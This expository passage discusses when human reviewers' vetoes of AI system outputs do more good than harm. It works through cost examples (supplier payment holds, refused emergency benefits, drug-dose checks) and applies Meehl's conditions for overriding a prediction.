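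It would be wrong to release a random tenth of the drug doses vetoed as suspected overdoses, so vetoes meant to prevent severe harm have to be evaluated in other ways. In the radiology experiment, five specialists judged every patient regardless of what anyone else had decided, so no cases were missing. A hospital could have specialists judge a sample of vetoed and allowed outputs, though it would learn only whether the reviewer agreed with them. It could also plant outputs that it knows to be wrong, or run a blocked action on a copy of the system where it can do no damage. Planted errors show how often reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that were planted, but not how they would handle unforeseen ones.

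### When most vetoes are needless

The consequences of errors are often more lopsided for vetoes than for forecasts. By the inequality for yes-or-no overrides, vetoes do more good than harm if the share that are justified exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a justified veto and *L* is the loss from a needless one. Depending on *G* and *L*, this threshold can be tiny or close to 100%.

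Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, and a reviewer can hold any payment for a day while someone phones the supplier. A hold costs £200 in staff time and late fees, and a fraudulent payment costs the company £50,000. Of 100 holds, 95 are needless.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to approve emergency payments of £300, and a reviewer can refuse them. Of 100 refusals, 80 are justified and save £300 each. The other 20 are needless and leave households without money for rent or food, which costs the households and public services an average of £2,000 per refusal.

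| | Holding supplier payments | Refusing emergency payments |
|---|---|---|
| Justified vetoes | 5 | 80 |
| Gain from each | £49,800 | £300 |
| Needless vetoes | 95 | 20 |
| Loss from each | £200 | £2,000 |
| **Net result** | **£230,000 gained** | **£16,000 lost** |
| Share that must be justified | 0.4% | 87% |

The company's reviewer is usually wrong but still saves it a great deal of money. The company would gain £30,000 even if only 1 hold in 100 stopped a fraud, so it doesn't need precise estimates. The agency's reviewer does harm despite usually being right, so the agency should either remove the reviewer's power to refuse payments or reserve it for cases with very strong evidence.

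The harm differs mainly because of what happens after the veto. A held payment can still go out tomorrow, whereas a refused household may have lost its home by the time anyone corrects the mistake. The agency could make its vetoes much less harmful by paying £100 at once and checking before it pays the rest. But if an AI system recommends sending an ambulance, even a five-minute hold may be as bad as a refusal.

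Holds that take little effort can also become less effective with use. A reviewer who has phoned 50 honest suppliers in a row may stop listening carefully to the answers. The company should periodically check that its holds still catch planted frauds, and it should count the time the reviewer spends reviewing payments that go through.

### Meehl's conditions for a reviewer

Suppose an AI system recommends stopping a man's disability payments because he missed a medical assessment. The reviewer has a hospital letter showing that he was having surgery that morning. This meets all four of Meehl's conditions. Anyone can check the letter with the hospital, and a man in surgery can't attend an appointment. His age, record and attitude to the agency make no difference, and no theory of human behaviour is needed. The reviewer only has to confirm that the system didn't already have the letter before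 blocking the recommendation.

If the reviewer instead claims that the man "sounded genuine" on the phone, that claim meets none of the conditions. A colleague might have heard the call differently, and many people who sound genuine have no good reason for missing an appointment. An agency that wants vetoes to correct errors should usually reject a veto based on such a claim.

Meehl's conditions apply to predictions, so they are the wrong test when a reviewer objects to the rule itself, for example because stopping someone's payments for a first missed appointment seems cruel. The reviewer should have to state the reason openly so that the agency can decide whether to change the rule for everyone.

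The conditions are too strict when a mistake could cause severe harm and a pause would cause little. Suppose an AI system recommends giving a child ten times the usual dose of a drug. The pharmacist knows that a few rare illnesses call for very high doses, and thinks there is a 10% chance that this dose is a dangerous mistake. That chance easily justifies a ten-minute delay to phone the doctor, even though it is far from the near-certainty of a broken leg and would not justify cancelling the prescription for good.

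Waiting to veto until a warning sign is almost certainly linked to the outcome can be especially dangerous with a new kind of system. People are confident that a broken leg will keep someone at home because they have seen many injuries do so. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI agent that acts in a way no earlier system did, and the first clear case may be the accident that the veto was supposed to prevent.

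Sometimes blocking an output is as dangerous as allowing it. If an AI system recommends emergency surgery, the patient may die from the operation or from not having it. When the two dangers are about equal, a veto has to be right more than half the time to do any good. Weak evidence is no longer enough, and the surgeon needs evidence much closer to the decisive kind in the broken-leg exception.

Weak evidence is sometimes enough for a pause, but a reviewer who only had to imagine a disaster could justify blocking almost anything. An organisation can guard against this by requiring the reviewer to name the harm, the check that would settle the matter and the time at which the pause will end. For example, a pharmacist who suspects an overdose can phone the doctor to check and end the pause after ten minutes. A pharmacist who only feels uneasy about the software would have no specific question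 for the doctor and so could not meet this requirement.
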